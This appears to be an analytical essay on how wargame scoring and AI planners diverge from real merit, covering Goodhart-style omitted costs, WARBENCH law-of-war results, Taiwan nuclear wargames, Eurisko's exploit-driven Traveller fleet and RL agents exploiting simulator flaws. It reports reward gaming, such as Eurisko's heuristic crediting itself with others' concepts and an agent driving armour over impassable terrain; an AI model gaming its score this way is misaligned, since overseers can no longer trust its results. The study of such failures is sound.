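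The result depends on the system optimising all the way, since a staff that stopped at plan 2 would be better off than when it started. (Searching through more plans gets further down the table, as the next section discusses.) The trade between protection and ground must also get worse as it goes on. If giving up one point of protection always gained exactly one point of ground, the total would stay at 15 however lopsided the plan became.

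Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this second condition precisely. For every level u, the set of states that are possible and worth at least u must be compact. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. One common reason for this is that the value gained per unit of resources,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

shrinks towards zero as attribute i grows. In the example this ratio is 1/(2G) for ground and 1/(2P) for protecting civilians. At plan 3 these are 1/18 and 1/6, so resources would do three times as much good protecting civilians as taking more ground.

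How bad the end state is depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. In the example, protection can't fall below zero, so the worst total is 9.95. A real campaign can do worse than neglect its ally. It can lose the ally's bases, then its friendship, and then face it as an enemy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any level of value, full optimisation ends below that level if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. They also prove that this guarantee requires the compactness condition.

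War seems to meet these conditions fairly well, because aircraft and time are scarce and civilian harm or escalation can become very severe. The model fits less well where the score and the omitted factor improve together, as when taking the port quickly also spares the town a siege. Both can keep improving only while Blue has slack to use up.

The paper considers two remedies. The first is to have the system hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. In the example, this would freeze both kinds of protection at 7, and Blue, with no spare resources, would gain no ground. The system would also have to avoid affecting a long and partly unknown list of things, which the researchers admit is difficult. The second remedy is to revise the score as the situation changes so that it rewards whatever matters most at each point, as an umpire would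 by starting to score protection at plan 2. This works only if the system makes no pointless sacrifices and changes the world slowly enough for the umpire to react.

### Victory conditions nobody wrote down

A professional game usually has a written goal, such as defeating a country called Orange, and an unwritten one, such as doing so without starting a war with Red. Weuve and colleagues observe that players often ignore the unwritten goal, which is how someone can win a game by starting a global war. Designers think of this goal as common sense, but it concerns politics above the players' own level. Junior officers tend to fall back on tactics when faced with such matters, so telling them to use common sense would do little good. Weuve and colleagues want designers to ask why each implicit goal is not explicit, and how they can tell that the players have understood it.

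Even a written victory condition can leave out nearly everything that matters. Many historical hobby games measure players against what really happened, so the German player may "win" if Berlin holds out until October 1945, even though the country's cities are in ruins. Hobbyists understand what such a win means, but a senior officer who sees only the word "victory" in the summary of a professional game may not know what it leaves out.

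A wargame's rules cannot cover everything, a problem lawyers and economists have also met with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that an AI system's reward will always have gaps too, and that people fill such gaps by considering what their community thinks is wrong. An AI system does so only if someone builds in that ability. An officer ordered to take a port knows without a rule that he may not poison its water supply. But some players start global wars in wargames, which suggests that officers fill the gaps unevenly.

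### Tactical quality and the law

Language models may have learned some of these norms from human writing. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the law of war. They took 136 tactical situations from conflicts since 1945, disguised the countries and places, and had nine models respond to each. They scored tactical quality from 0 to 1, with points for choosing the right targets, allocating forces, timing and preserving one's own troops. None of the four categories mentions civilians. A separate compliance score is the share of legal constraints that the model's decisions respected.

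Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of compliance with the law, at 92.0 percent. The three large open models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 percent, and three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 percent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent. Models with better tactics were mostly also more lawful.

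But the two scores can diverge within a single model. Li and colleagues compressed the small models by storing their weights in 4 bits instead of 16, as an army might do to run them on field equipment.

| Model | Tactical quality, 16-bit | Tactical quality, 4-bit | Compliance, 16-bit | Compliance, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 0.12 | 35.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 0.15 | 38.5% | 14.5% |
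| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 31.0% | 7.5% |

When compressed, Qwen lost about a fifth of its tactical quality and more than three-fifths of its compliance. A staff tracking only the tactical score would have thought the compressed version slightly worse. These models were too weak to advise anyone even before compression, so the comparison is mainly useful as a warning that a tactical score alone can miss a large loss of compliance.

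Models that mentioned the relevant legal constraints more often also obeyed them more often. Li and colleagues infer that models mostly overlook the law rather than defy it. General ability could produce the same pattern, since the nine models differ greatly in size. Better evidence for the inference comes from five models whose compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points when they reasoned before answering, while their tactical quality rose by only 0.02.

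How often a model refused to answer was a poor guide to how often it complied. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios and Claude 8.1 percent, yet Claude complied more often. All three closed commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, and no model refused any from the former Soviet Union.

In one scenario, rebels hold a six-storey building beside a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2 forbade its tanks to fire high-explosive rounds at the building in case it collapsed onto the hospital, which was the only danger the scenario spelled out. But it also ordered snipers to shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that these vehicles stood in the courtyard shared with the hospital, where exploding fuel would probably have killed many of the people the plan was meant to protect.

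That scenario's prompt also tells the model to address international law and proportionality. WARBENCH therefore gives little indication of what models do when the prompt doesn't mention the law, and compliance could well be lower then. The scoring is also open to doubt, because the three language models that served as judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude and DeepSeek, were among the models being tested. They applied checklists written by experts in military law. In a check on 27 scenarios, five models using the checklists agreed with human experts 88.9 percent of the time on average, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

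WARBENCH also asks for a single decision, so it may miss harm that builds up over a longer crisis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* ran 90 simulated crises with three older models. All three models attacked civilian objects, LLaMA-3.1 about 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini-2.5 about 0.9 times. The average casualty value of the chosen actions, a measure of the civilian harm a model would tolerate, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

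### Taiwan without and with nuclear weapons

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, built a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and ran it 24 times. Cancian and Heginbotham report in *The First Battle of the Next War* (January 2023) that the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members.

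The game left out nuclear weapons. In *‘A bloody mess’ with ‘terrible loss of life’* (Insinna and Katz, 2022), Becca Wasser, a professional wargamer who took part, says this made sense for play because a game has to be narrow to be manageable. As a result, she said, neither side had to consider whether its conventional attacks might lead to nuclear war.

CSIS and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later added nuclear weapons to the game and ran it 15 times. *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* (Cancian and Heginbotham, December 2024) reports that favourable outcomes were still possible but total victory was not, and that three of the 15 games ended in nuclear holocaust. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule.

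The first report mentioned that failing to take Taiwan might destabilise the Party, and in the nuclear game this danger gave Chinese teams a reason to gamble. A Blue plan that crushes the invasion as completely as possible therefore looks excellent in the first game but could be among the most dangerous in the second. The first report recommended that the United States strengthen deterrence. The second also recommended preparing ways for China to back down without losing face, and found that American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to dissuade China from gambling.

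The success rates of the two sets can't be compared because the first report describes whether Taiwan stayed autonomous, while the second describes favourable outcomes short of total victory. The researchers ran the second set to study nuclear use, so they had reason to choose situations that might lead to it. Three in 15 is also not a forecast. Even if all 15 games had been independent runs of one situation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent.

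The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) used two exercises to study how a larger and more varied Chinese nuclear arsenal would affect a war over Taiwan. In both, Red threatened nuclear use at the start to keep the United States out. In one, Red used a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam after Blue attacked the Chinese mainland, a consequence that the first CSIS game could not represent. With only two exercises, any difference between them could be due to the players' temperaments.

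Including a factor doesn't settle how much weight it deserves. The conservative Heritage Foundation (2026) ran a Taiwan exercise that included nuclear weapons and concluded that escalation could stay below a large-scale strategic exchange, and that the United States would be acutely short of smaller nuclear weapons. The CSIS and MIT team, in the Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, concluded that its games supported presidents who saw no need for a larger arsenal. The outcomes conflict less than the advice does, since 12 of the team's 15 games also ended without a holocaust. The other three did not, so one exercise that stayed limited is weak evidence that the next one would.

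### When an omission does no harm

Designers can fairly reply that every game must leave things out, and that a missing factor does no harm if including it would not change the answer to the question the game was built to study. A game that estimates how many days an army needs to cross the Channel can leave out public opinion, which doesn't affect how fast ships load. Analysts can't use the same game to decide whether the government should send the army, because public opinion matters to that decision.

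For a comparison of plans, the condition can be written down. Let H(p) be the omitted cost of plan p, in the same points as the score S(p). If p beats q in the game, it still deserves to win as long as

S(p) − S(q) > H(p) − H(q).

Leaving a factor out of the model doesn't change how plans compare if the factor affects them all equally, and small differences may not matter either. An invasion game that lasts a few weeks may be able to ignore Taiwan's fuel stocks if every plan leaves them about equal, but a blockade game can't. In the 26 blockade games that CSIS ran for *Lights Out?*, China could do particular damage in Taiwan's energy sector.

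The condition is harder to meet when the omitted cost is a small chance of something terrible. Suppose a plan with strikes on the Chinese mainland scores 80, a plan without them scores 70, and the staff counts a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000 points. If the strikes raise the risk of nuclear war by one percentage point, they erase the 10-point lead. No wargame can measure that risk to within a percentage point, so a game without nuclear weapons can't support a choice between these two plans. Such a game could still help compare two ways of defending the same beaches, if neither is more likely to provoke a nuclear response.

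The staff can do this calculation after the game without adding a penalty for nuclear risk to the rules. They would report that the strikes are worth 10 points and that one extra percentage point of nuclear risk would cancel that gain, and the commander could then judge whether the strikes add less risk than that. This avoids a designer's possible objection that an invented penalty would be worse than none, since players would accept it whenever they gained more points than it took away, as with the capped penalty for villages.

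## Why stronger search finds more errors in the rules

A staff officer who drafts three plans for taking the port will probably not think of parking fuel trucks on the road. A program that tries every unit in every hex will soon find that move and, because a flaw in the game gives it a high score, rank it first. Flaws in the tables, turn order and scoring therefore do more harm as planners search more options, and in simple cases the increase can be calculated.

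### The best of many plans

The first section split a plan's score into merit and artifact, S(p) = M(p) + A(p). Suppose that merit and artifact are independent, and that each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across all the plans a staff might consider. The variances of independent quantities add, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the winning plan's average score, which is 2.2 in a search of 10 plans and 4.6 in a search of 1,000. Merit and artifact vary equally, so on average each supplies half of that score. If their spreads differ, merit's average share of a score s is

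s × σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_A²),

where σ_M and σ_A are the standard deviations of merit and artifact.

| Plans compared | Winner's score | Merit in it | Artifact in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

Under these assumptions, the merit of the top-scoring plan doubles when the search grows from 10 plans to 1,000, but the score overstates that merit by a growing amount. If an attack is only worth making when its merit is above 3, a staff that has compared 1,000 plans will see a score of 4.6 and recommend an attack it should call off. If the staff could rank the same 1,000 plans by merit directly, the best would have a merit of 3.2.

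Cruder rules raise the winning plan's score but lower its actual merit. If the artifact's standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the best of 1,000 plans scores 7.2 on average, of which only 1.4 is merit. A sponsor who saw both results without knowing this would prefer the plan from the cruder game.

Independence is also a generous assumption. In the previous section's example, the game scores ground gained but not the protection of civilians or of an ally's bases, and all three draw on the same resources. Suppose a program picks plans at random, with equal probability, from those that use up Blue's resources, and keeps the one that gains the most ground. The real value of the plan it keeps averages 14.9 if it picks only one, 13.7 if it picks 10 and 10.4 if it picks 1,000. Here more searching lowers the real value from early on, because plans that gain more ground leave fewer resources for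 protecting civilians and bases.

### When a few errors are very large

Under a normal distribution, very large artifacts hardly ever occur. That may be a reasonable model for a combat table that rounds the odds, since rounding gives many plans a small advantage or disadvantage. It is a poor model for the halting rule, which has no effect on most plans but gives an enormous advantage to the few that put trucks on the road.

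Suppose merit varies as before, but one plan in 1,000 uses a flaw worth 20 points and the other 999 have no artifact.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one uses the flaw | Winner's average merit | Winner's average merit if the designer fixes the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.50 | 3.85 |

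Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the rules, and any plan that does so beats every plan that doesn't, whatever its merit. A program that compares 1,000 plans usually finds the flaw, so it ends up with a worse plan than a staff that compares only 100. With 10,000 plans, about ten use the flaw and the program picks the best of them. That plan is slightly better than the one it finds among 1,000, but still far worse than the same search would find in a game without the flaw.

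The worst case is an artifact with no upper limit and a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, if the chance that a plan's artifact exceeds a is 1/a, the largest of 1,000 artifacts is above 1,400 about half the time. Differences in merit of a point or two then almost never affect which plan wins, so the winner is on average no better than a plan picked at random.

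Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar divide in the training of language models. Developers often train a model on a reward estimated from human judgements, which always contains some error. To limit the damage, they penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, using KL divergence, a standard gauge of how much two probability distributions differ. If the error has a light tail, relaxing the penalty can make the best policies as useful as desired. If the tail is heavy, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

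Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed error, though they warn that future sources of reward may not be. Their result doesn't apply directly to wargames, where points are usually capped. But points are also capped in the example with the 20-point flaw, and a stronger search still chose a worse plan there.

### Eurisko's fleet

Eurisko is the classic example of a program that searched a game's rules harder than its players did. Its inventor, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, wanted a program that could discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in any field he described to it, and he wasn't especially interested in wargames. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, lists eight fields, including number theory, three-dimensional computer chips and the design of naval fleets.

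The fleets were for Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits and then fight each other. Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that designing a single ship involved about fifty decisions on things such as armour, fuel and guns, and that a fleet could have as many as 100 ships. No computer could try every combination, so Eurisko had to learn which ones were worth trying.

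Lenat gave Eurisko descriptions of 146 Traveller concepts and a way to simulate battles. Each concept had a worth, up to a maximum of 1,000. Energy guns started at 500, but the simulated battles showed that ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them, and Eurisko cut their worth to 100. At first it changed the fleets at random. Later it detected patterns, such as that more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour all helped, and turned these into heuristics that guided later designs.

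The program worked in three nested loops, choosing a topic, then a task within that topic, then a heuristic to apply to the task. In one run it gave Traveller its own task list, and days later, when it had run out of things to try, it merged the list back into its general work on games. In all, it simulated some 10,000 battles over several weeks.

Most entrants at the 1981 tournament brought about twenty lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships. According to a list in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, a thread on a Traveller forum, 75 of them belonged to a single class. They were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

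*What is a Safari Ship?*, another thread on the same forum, quotes Lenat's description of a typical battle. In the first exchange of fire, Eurisko lost 15 of its 96 ships and sank five of the enemy's 20, so it lost 16 percent of its fleet while the enemy lost 25 percent. That left 81 ships against 15. After the second exchange it was 70 against 11, and after two more, 46 against one.

Real navies also choose between many cheap ships and a few expensive ones, so that choice isn't obviously an exploit. Other features of the fleet depended more plainly on the rules. Most of the ships carried a single laser among fifty or so weapon batteries. Lenat writes that the laser was useless in combat and served only to absorb damage, because the rules distributed damage among a ship's parts in a "somewhat unrealistic" way. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed and very agile ship that almost no enemy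 could hit. Eurisko derived this design from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round while the rest of its fleet was destroyed. It then designed another ship solely to kill enemy lifeboats, in case an opponent used the same tactic.

Most opponents surrendered within minutes. A member of the forum writes that the runner-up had also brought many small, agile ships but no unhittable one, and resigned when Lenat explained how their battle would go. If that is right, a human player had found much of the same fleet design, and the program's extra searching added the unhittable ship that made its fleet unbeatable.

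### How much of the win was Lenat's

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. He left the program running each night, and each morning he read the results, encouraged the ideas that looked promising and removed mistakes. He says the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the importance of the rest and caught flawed design rules that would have wasted a great deal of time.

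This kind of supervision did nothing to keep artifacts out. Lenat had never played Traveller or, as far as he could remember, watched anyone play it, so he could hardly judge whether a design made sense for a space navy. He was removing designs that wouldn't win. A human who filters plans by their score adds to the search, which in the earlier arithmetic would be like comparing more plans. To reduce the artifact in the winning plan, the human would need to know something about merit that the score does not reflect.

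Lenat did catch one trick, though it concerned Eurisko's own bookkeeping and not Traveller. The program recorded which heuristic had created each concept and credited that heuristic. Lenat noticed that the worth of one new heuristic kept rising, although it did nothing useful. It looked for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

### The changed rules and the second win

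For 1982 the organisers changed the rules significantly and published the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough time in the first year, but that the heuristics Eurisko had learned were general enough to work with the new rules. Eurisko won again. The organisers then told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournament if he entered and won in 1983, so he did not enter.

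Accounts of the 1982 fleet are sketchy and hard to reconcile. One forum member understood that it consisted of fast, unarmoured ships, because that year's higher technology level made power, and so agility, much cheaper. Another described large groups of "buffered planetoids", hulls made from asteroids. A popular story says that Eurisko sank its own damaged ships to keep the fleet fast. In the forum thread, this appears only as one reader's tentative interpretation of a magazine article, and Johnson, writing two years after the event, does not mention it.

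The second win could mean that Eurisko had learned something general about designing fleets. It could also mean that the new rules kept the main difference between the tournament and a war, which was that each battle had no effect on the next. A contributor to *What is a Safari Ship?* argues that this shaped the 1981 fleet. Its ships met the tournament's requirement for travel between stars by carrying fuel in drop tanks, external tanks that a ship discards. If the survivors of one battle had needed to travel to another star system for the next, leaving behind any ships that couldn't make the journey, the fleet would have forfeited its second match. The contributor says the program would have designed a very different fleet under such rules.

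Lenat's figures suggest that attrition alone could have been enough to beat Eurisko's fleet. In the first exchange, each enemy ship sank about three-quarters of a ship on average, and each of Eurisko's ships sank about a twentieth of one. At those rates, Eurisko's 46 surviving ships would lose to a fresh fleet of twenty in four rounds and leave it with about fifteen ships. This is not a prediction, because in a real campaign the second opponent might also have suffered losses, but it shows how much Eurisko's fleet depended on starting each match at full strength.

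Players still argue about whether the drop tanks were legal. One forum member says they broke the 1981 rules and the referees should have disqualified the fleet. Another replies that the organisers didn't ban them until 1983. Traveller's published rules for these battles made external tanks vulnerable to damage, but nobody in the thread knew whether the umpires had enforced this.

It is also hard to say how much the result depended on Eurisko. One critic on the forum calls the project a fairly trivial exercise that found where a badly tested set of rules broke down. Others reply that if it had been trivial in 1981, another competitor would have done it, and that a program that fights the battles sensibly is still hard to write. The best test would be to repeat the search without Lenat's morning selections. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that someone found the code for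 Eurisko and its predecessor AM in public archives, though it is uncertain whether the Traveller part is included. Until someone repeats the search, the 60/40 split is only Lenat's estimate.

### Agents that learn in combat simulators

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. It doesn't need anyone to read its results each morning, and it can fight far more battles than Eurisko did. Goecks and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory trained such programs to command a brigade-sized attack called TigerClaw. Blue had to cross a wadi, a dry valley with only a few crossing points, and defeat the Red force on the other side. The researchers built the scenario in both a modified version of StarCraft II and OpSim, a military planning simulator.

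In StarCraft II, the program earned 10 points for crossing the wadi and 10 for each Red unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for retreating and 10 for each of its own units that Red destroyed. A commander who follows this scoring should accept losing nine companies to destroy ten. After 8,000 training battles, the program did slightly better than a human player and lost fewer units. But the human baseline was only ten battles, which is weak evidence of how the program compares with good officers.

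In OpSim, the program fought 212,000 battles in 44 hours. It cut Blue's losses from about 4 units per battle to 0.4 and raised Red's from 5.4 to 8.4, compared with a commander that followed rules written by military experts. It did this by fighting only with its most lethal armoured units and keeping vulnerable ones out of contact. This may be good tactics, or it may be an artifact of a simulator that lets armour hold ground that, in reality, it could hold only with support from the units kept back. The casualty figures can't show which explanation is right.

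The reward in OpSim also trades losses against time. Blue loses 1 point when one of its units dies, and 0.01 points per step for every kilometre between it and its goal. Being ten kilometres away for ten steps therefore loses Blue as many points as the death of a unit. Goecks and colleagues admit that the trained programs would sacrifice units for a higher final reward in a way that a human commander might not accept. They tried to prevent this by penalising losses, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals.

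They also report that, in early experiments, the program found a flaw in the simulator that let armoured units cross terrain that was supposed to be impassable. In a scenario built around a wadi with few crossing points, this could remove most of the problem that Blue had to solve. The researchers say that such exploits often go unnoticed during training, and that they found them only by carefully examining the finished program's behaviour. They could not have detected this one from the reward, which would rise whether the program had learned to use the crossings well or to ignore them.

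### Where the learning fails

An agent's exploits matter only if it plays the game well, and many agents in larger combat simulations have not. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) set out to build a superhuman agent that could advise military planners. They noted that no AI agent had yet generally outperformed humans at wargaming. They used Atlatl, a simple hex-based simulator from the Naval Postgraduate School, as their test bed.

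On one fixed starting position, the learning agents scored about 1,096 and 1,071, and a scripted agent scored 814. An agent that always starts from the same position can learn that position's quirks as well as some tactics, and the scores do not show how much each contributed.

Another of their experiments shows that selection can also help. They collected many agents, some scripted and some trained, and for each one built a model to predict the final score if that agent kept playing. At every step the system used the agent with the highest predicted score. It beat the best single agent by 62.6 percent, and adding weak agents to the collection improved it further.

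In his doctoral dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) then tried the same idea at three levels of command on a larger board, with 9 to 27 units a side. Over 10,000 games, the full system averaged −949, while a simple script averaged 94. Black suggests several reasons, including conflicts between the levels and poor tuning of the parts after he combined them. He also found that predictions at the top level were much less accurate. The selection effect may have contributed, because when predictions are poor, a system that always picks the highest one tends to pick the agent whose prediction is most inflated.

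The combinations that came closest to the script prioritised capturing cities, which earn many points in Atlatl. Black concludes that designers must make sure a scoring system rewards the behaviour they want. His commander agents showed the opposite mismatch, with moves that looked sensible in the replays but strongly negative scores.

A simpler system that Black had built earlier, for a smaller board, did much better. It used learning only to decide where each group of three units should go, and left the fighting to scripts (Black and Darken, 2025, *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*). Against a scripted opponent it averaged 490 points, compared with about −1 for a fully scripted side and −603 for agents that learned to control each unit separately. But the system trained against the script it later faced in the test, apparently on the same ten starting positions. Its score therefore doesn't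 show how it would do against an enemy who behaves differently, and some of its advantage may come from habits of the script.

Two details of this system match gaps described in earlier sections. A city in Atlatl still belongs to a side after its unit leaves, until an enemy unit enters. When the board has one city, its owner earns 24 points in each of the 40 phases. A side that captures the city after ten phases and never loses it earns 720 points, more than the 600 available for destroying an entire six-unit enemy, and it doesn't need to leave a garrison. Black and Darken don't report that their agents abandoned cities, but the scoring would reward it. They also added a bonus at the end of the game, after finding that it discouraged units from moving into the enemy's range on the last turn.

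### Legal exploits and tampering

The lone laser, the fuel trucks and an ungarrisoned city all earn their points through moves the game allows. Tampering, by contrast, means changing a game's software, files or recorded score, and preventing it is a matter of computer security.

The armour on impassable terrain is harder to classify. The map marked the wadi as impassable, and a human umpire would have stopped the tanks at its edge, but the program let them enter. The agent gave its units only ordinary orders, so for a staff's purposes this was a legal exploit. In a computer game, the rule in force is the one the software applies, even if the designer meant something else.

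Legal exploits are easy to miss because the log looks normal, with units moving, fighting and arriving. Staff who read only the summary see that Blue's armour crossed early and won. To find the exploit, someone has to compare the route with the map. For Eurisko's fleet, someone would have had to ask why each ship with fifty weapon batteries carried a single useless laser.

Designers can also use strong search to improve their games. Goecks and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to find and repair weaknesses in simulators, since a program trained to maximise its score will find flaws that award points too easily. In the example with the 20-point flaw, fixing it and searching the same 1,000 plans again raises the winner's average merit from 1.4 to 3.2. If the game has other flaws, the next search will probably find one, so the designer has to repeat the process. The Traveller organisers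 went through this process only once before Eurisko beat their revised rules.

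## How an AI adviser scored by exercises learns to win the game

Eurisko and the agents in combat simulators played the games themselves. An AI adviser only proposes plans, and officers decide whether to follow them, but exercise scores can still shape what it proposes. Developers can train it on the scores. A staff can have it write many plans and keep the one that scores highest. A company with several versions of a model can release the one that scores best, or a user can write the exercise's goal into the prompt. Any of these can lead an adviser to recommend fuel trucks on the road to the port, though only training changes the model itself.

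### Training on outcomes

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a planning tool under development at the US Army Cyber Institute, meant to help the leader of a small unit plan an attack within about six hours on a computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000. The tool copies the terrain and the expected enemy position into a simulator, where a program trains by reinforcement learning and then recommends a plan. In the first prototype, two squads of about ten soldiers fight in a mock village at the Army's training centre in California. The table below shows how the program is rewarded.

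| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that moves closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that moves farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Time runs out after 5,000 steps | 0 |

Without movement points, a win with no losses earns 9.5 points, and a win that loses nine of the ten friendly soldiers still earns 5. A step forward followed by a step back earns 0.0012 movement points in total, so an agent that decides at every step could pace back and forth 2,500 times and collect 3 points without meeting the enemy. If a successful attack loses four soldiers and a failed one kills four enemies, attacking earns more than pacing on average only when it succeeds more than 71 percent of the time.

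This result comes from arithmetic on the table, and an agent may never learn it. Corbett also mentions a small penalty for every step, which would cancel the gain if it exceeded 0.0006 points. Most training methods discount later points, so points gained slowly lose more value than points from a quick win. If a step back lost as many points as a step forward gained, the loop would earn nothing.

The simulator's omissions are harder to fix. It has no vehicles, artillery or drones, and the squad moves in fixed formations without sending scouts ahead. The program receives only its own coordinates and those of the objective, which may be the enemy squad. A high-scoring plan can therefore depend on the enemy being exactly at the location given in the order. Corbett wants an agent trained for each mission, so each agent would practice on only one map against one expected enemy.

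The usual sign of exploitation in training is that the score rises while something it leaves out gets worse, which here might be the distance the squad walks in the open. One of Corbett's research questions is whether removing parts of the reward changes what the agents learn, and the same comparison could trace a suspicious behaviour to one line of the table. Researchers have already seen agents learn to exploit in training, as when Goecks and colleagues found their agent driving armour over impassable ground. They saw this in a simulator, though, not in an adviser that officers were using.

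### Writing many plans and keeping the best

Selection can favour exploits even if the model never learns from a score. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had the language model GPT-4 Turbo write plans for the TigerClaw attack from the previous section. (COA means course of action, the military term for a candidate plan.) The prompt contained excerpts from doctrine, the mission and a list of the units on both sides. The model gave each friendly unit one order, which the unit followed until the battle ended. It produced several plans in seconds, and a commander could choose one, ask for changes and see how it did in simulated battles.

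Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each variant of the system, simulated each plan ten times, and scored the battles with the same 10-point rewards and penalties as before. Plans written from text alone outscored, on average, every program that had learned the scenario by reinforcement learning. With human comments added, the best variant came within 3.4 percent of an expert human's average.

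The same plans lost more friendly units than the baselines did, with or without the comments, and destroyed about as many enemy units. Because the score is a simple sum, the plans' lead over the trained programs must have come mainly from getting more units across the river or from fewer retreats. Under this scoring, a unit that crosses and is then destroyed counts the same as one that never left, but it comes out 10 points ahead if it destroys one enemy before it is destroyed.

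Goecks and Waytowich attribute the losses to coarse control, since the baselines could redirect their units throughout the battle. That is plausible, and the losses do not prove an exploit, because GPT-4 Turbo had not trained on the scores and the researchers averaged all five plans instead of keeping the best. But a staff that kept the top-scoring plan would be choosing under a rule that forgives losses once a unit is over the river.

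The enemy was also predictable, since its ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The human commenter gave the same feedback on every plan, which was to send Blue's aircraft after the enemy aircraft and two groups of ground units after the artillery. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the commenter's knowledge of this enemy. Goecks and Waytowich say COA-GPT can adapt to new forces and terrain without retraining, but they leave other scenarios and a more realistic enemy to future work.

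Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, measured what happens when a side picks the best of several plans. They invented 50 scenarios and fixed Blue's plan in each. Blue won 92 percent of the simulated battles when Red used a single random plan, and 82 percent when Red drew eight plans and kept the highest-scoring one. Blue's advantage, a score on which 0.5 means the two plans are equally good, fell as Red drew more plans.

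| Plans Red draws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue's advantage | 0.516 | 0.498 | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.479 |

No model learned during this experiment, so the whole change came from sampling. There is no way to know whether Red's chosen plans were really better, because the score combines synthetic figures for effectiveness, cost and risk. Vidra and colleagues call this the main threat to their results and warn that the scores may reward artifacts that experts would reject.

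A second experiment suggests how that could happen. Five programs wrote plans for Blue, others criticised them from Red's side, and the system revised the best two to answer the strongest criticism. The system's final choice was a revised plan in 76 percent of scenarios, but the pressure that Red's reply put on Blue fell by only 0.002, from about 0.62, which is indistinguishable from no change. The final score also rewarded quality, agreement with doctrine and difference from the other plans, so the revised plans probably scored better on those criteria.

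A staff can look for the effect by ranking the same plans on a second measure. When Red's choice also took doctrine into account, it picked a different plan in 56 percent of scenarios, giving up a little quality for a larger gain in doctrine. A staff can also change something that ought to matter and see whether the result changes. Vidra and colleagues changed the wording that frames each scenario and got a difference of exactly zero, because a fault had stopped the setting from reaching the plans. Keeping the best plan has therefore been observed to raise the score, but the claim that staffs end up with exploits this way still rests on the selection arithmetic in the previous section.

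### Choosing the version that scores best

Developers usually train several versions of a model and have to choose which one to release, and wargame benchmarks offer a convenient score for comparing them. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), for example, tests how well language models read a situation, predict an opponent and form a plan. Li and colleagues warn that optimising for enemy casualties or ground gained risks repeating the old errors of attrition warfare, in which commanders treated wearing down the enemy as success in itself. A version that had learned to do the same would score higher on such a benchmark than one that hadn't.

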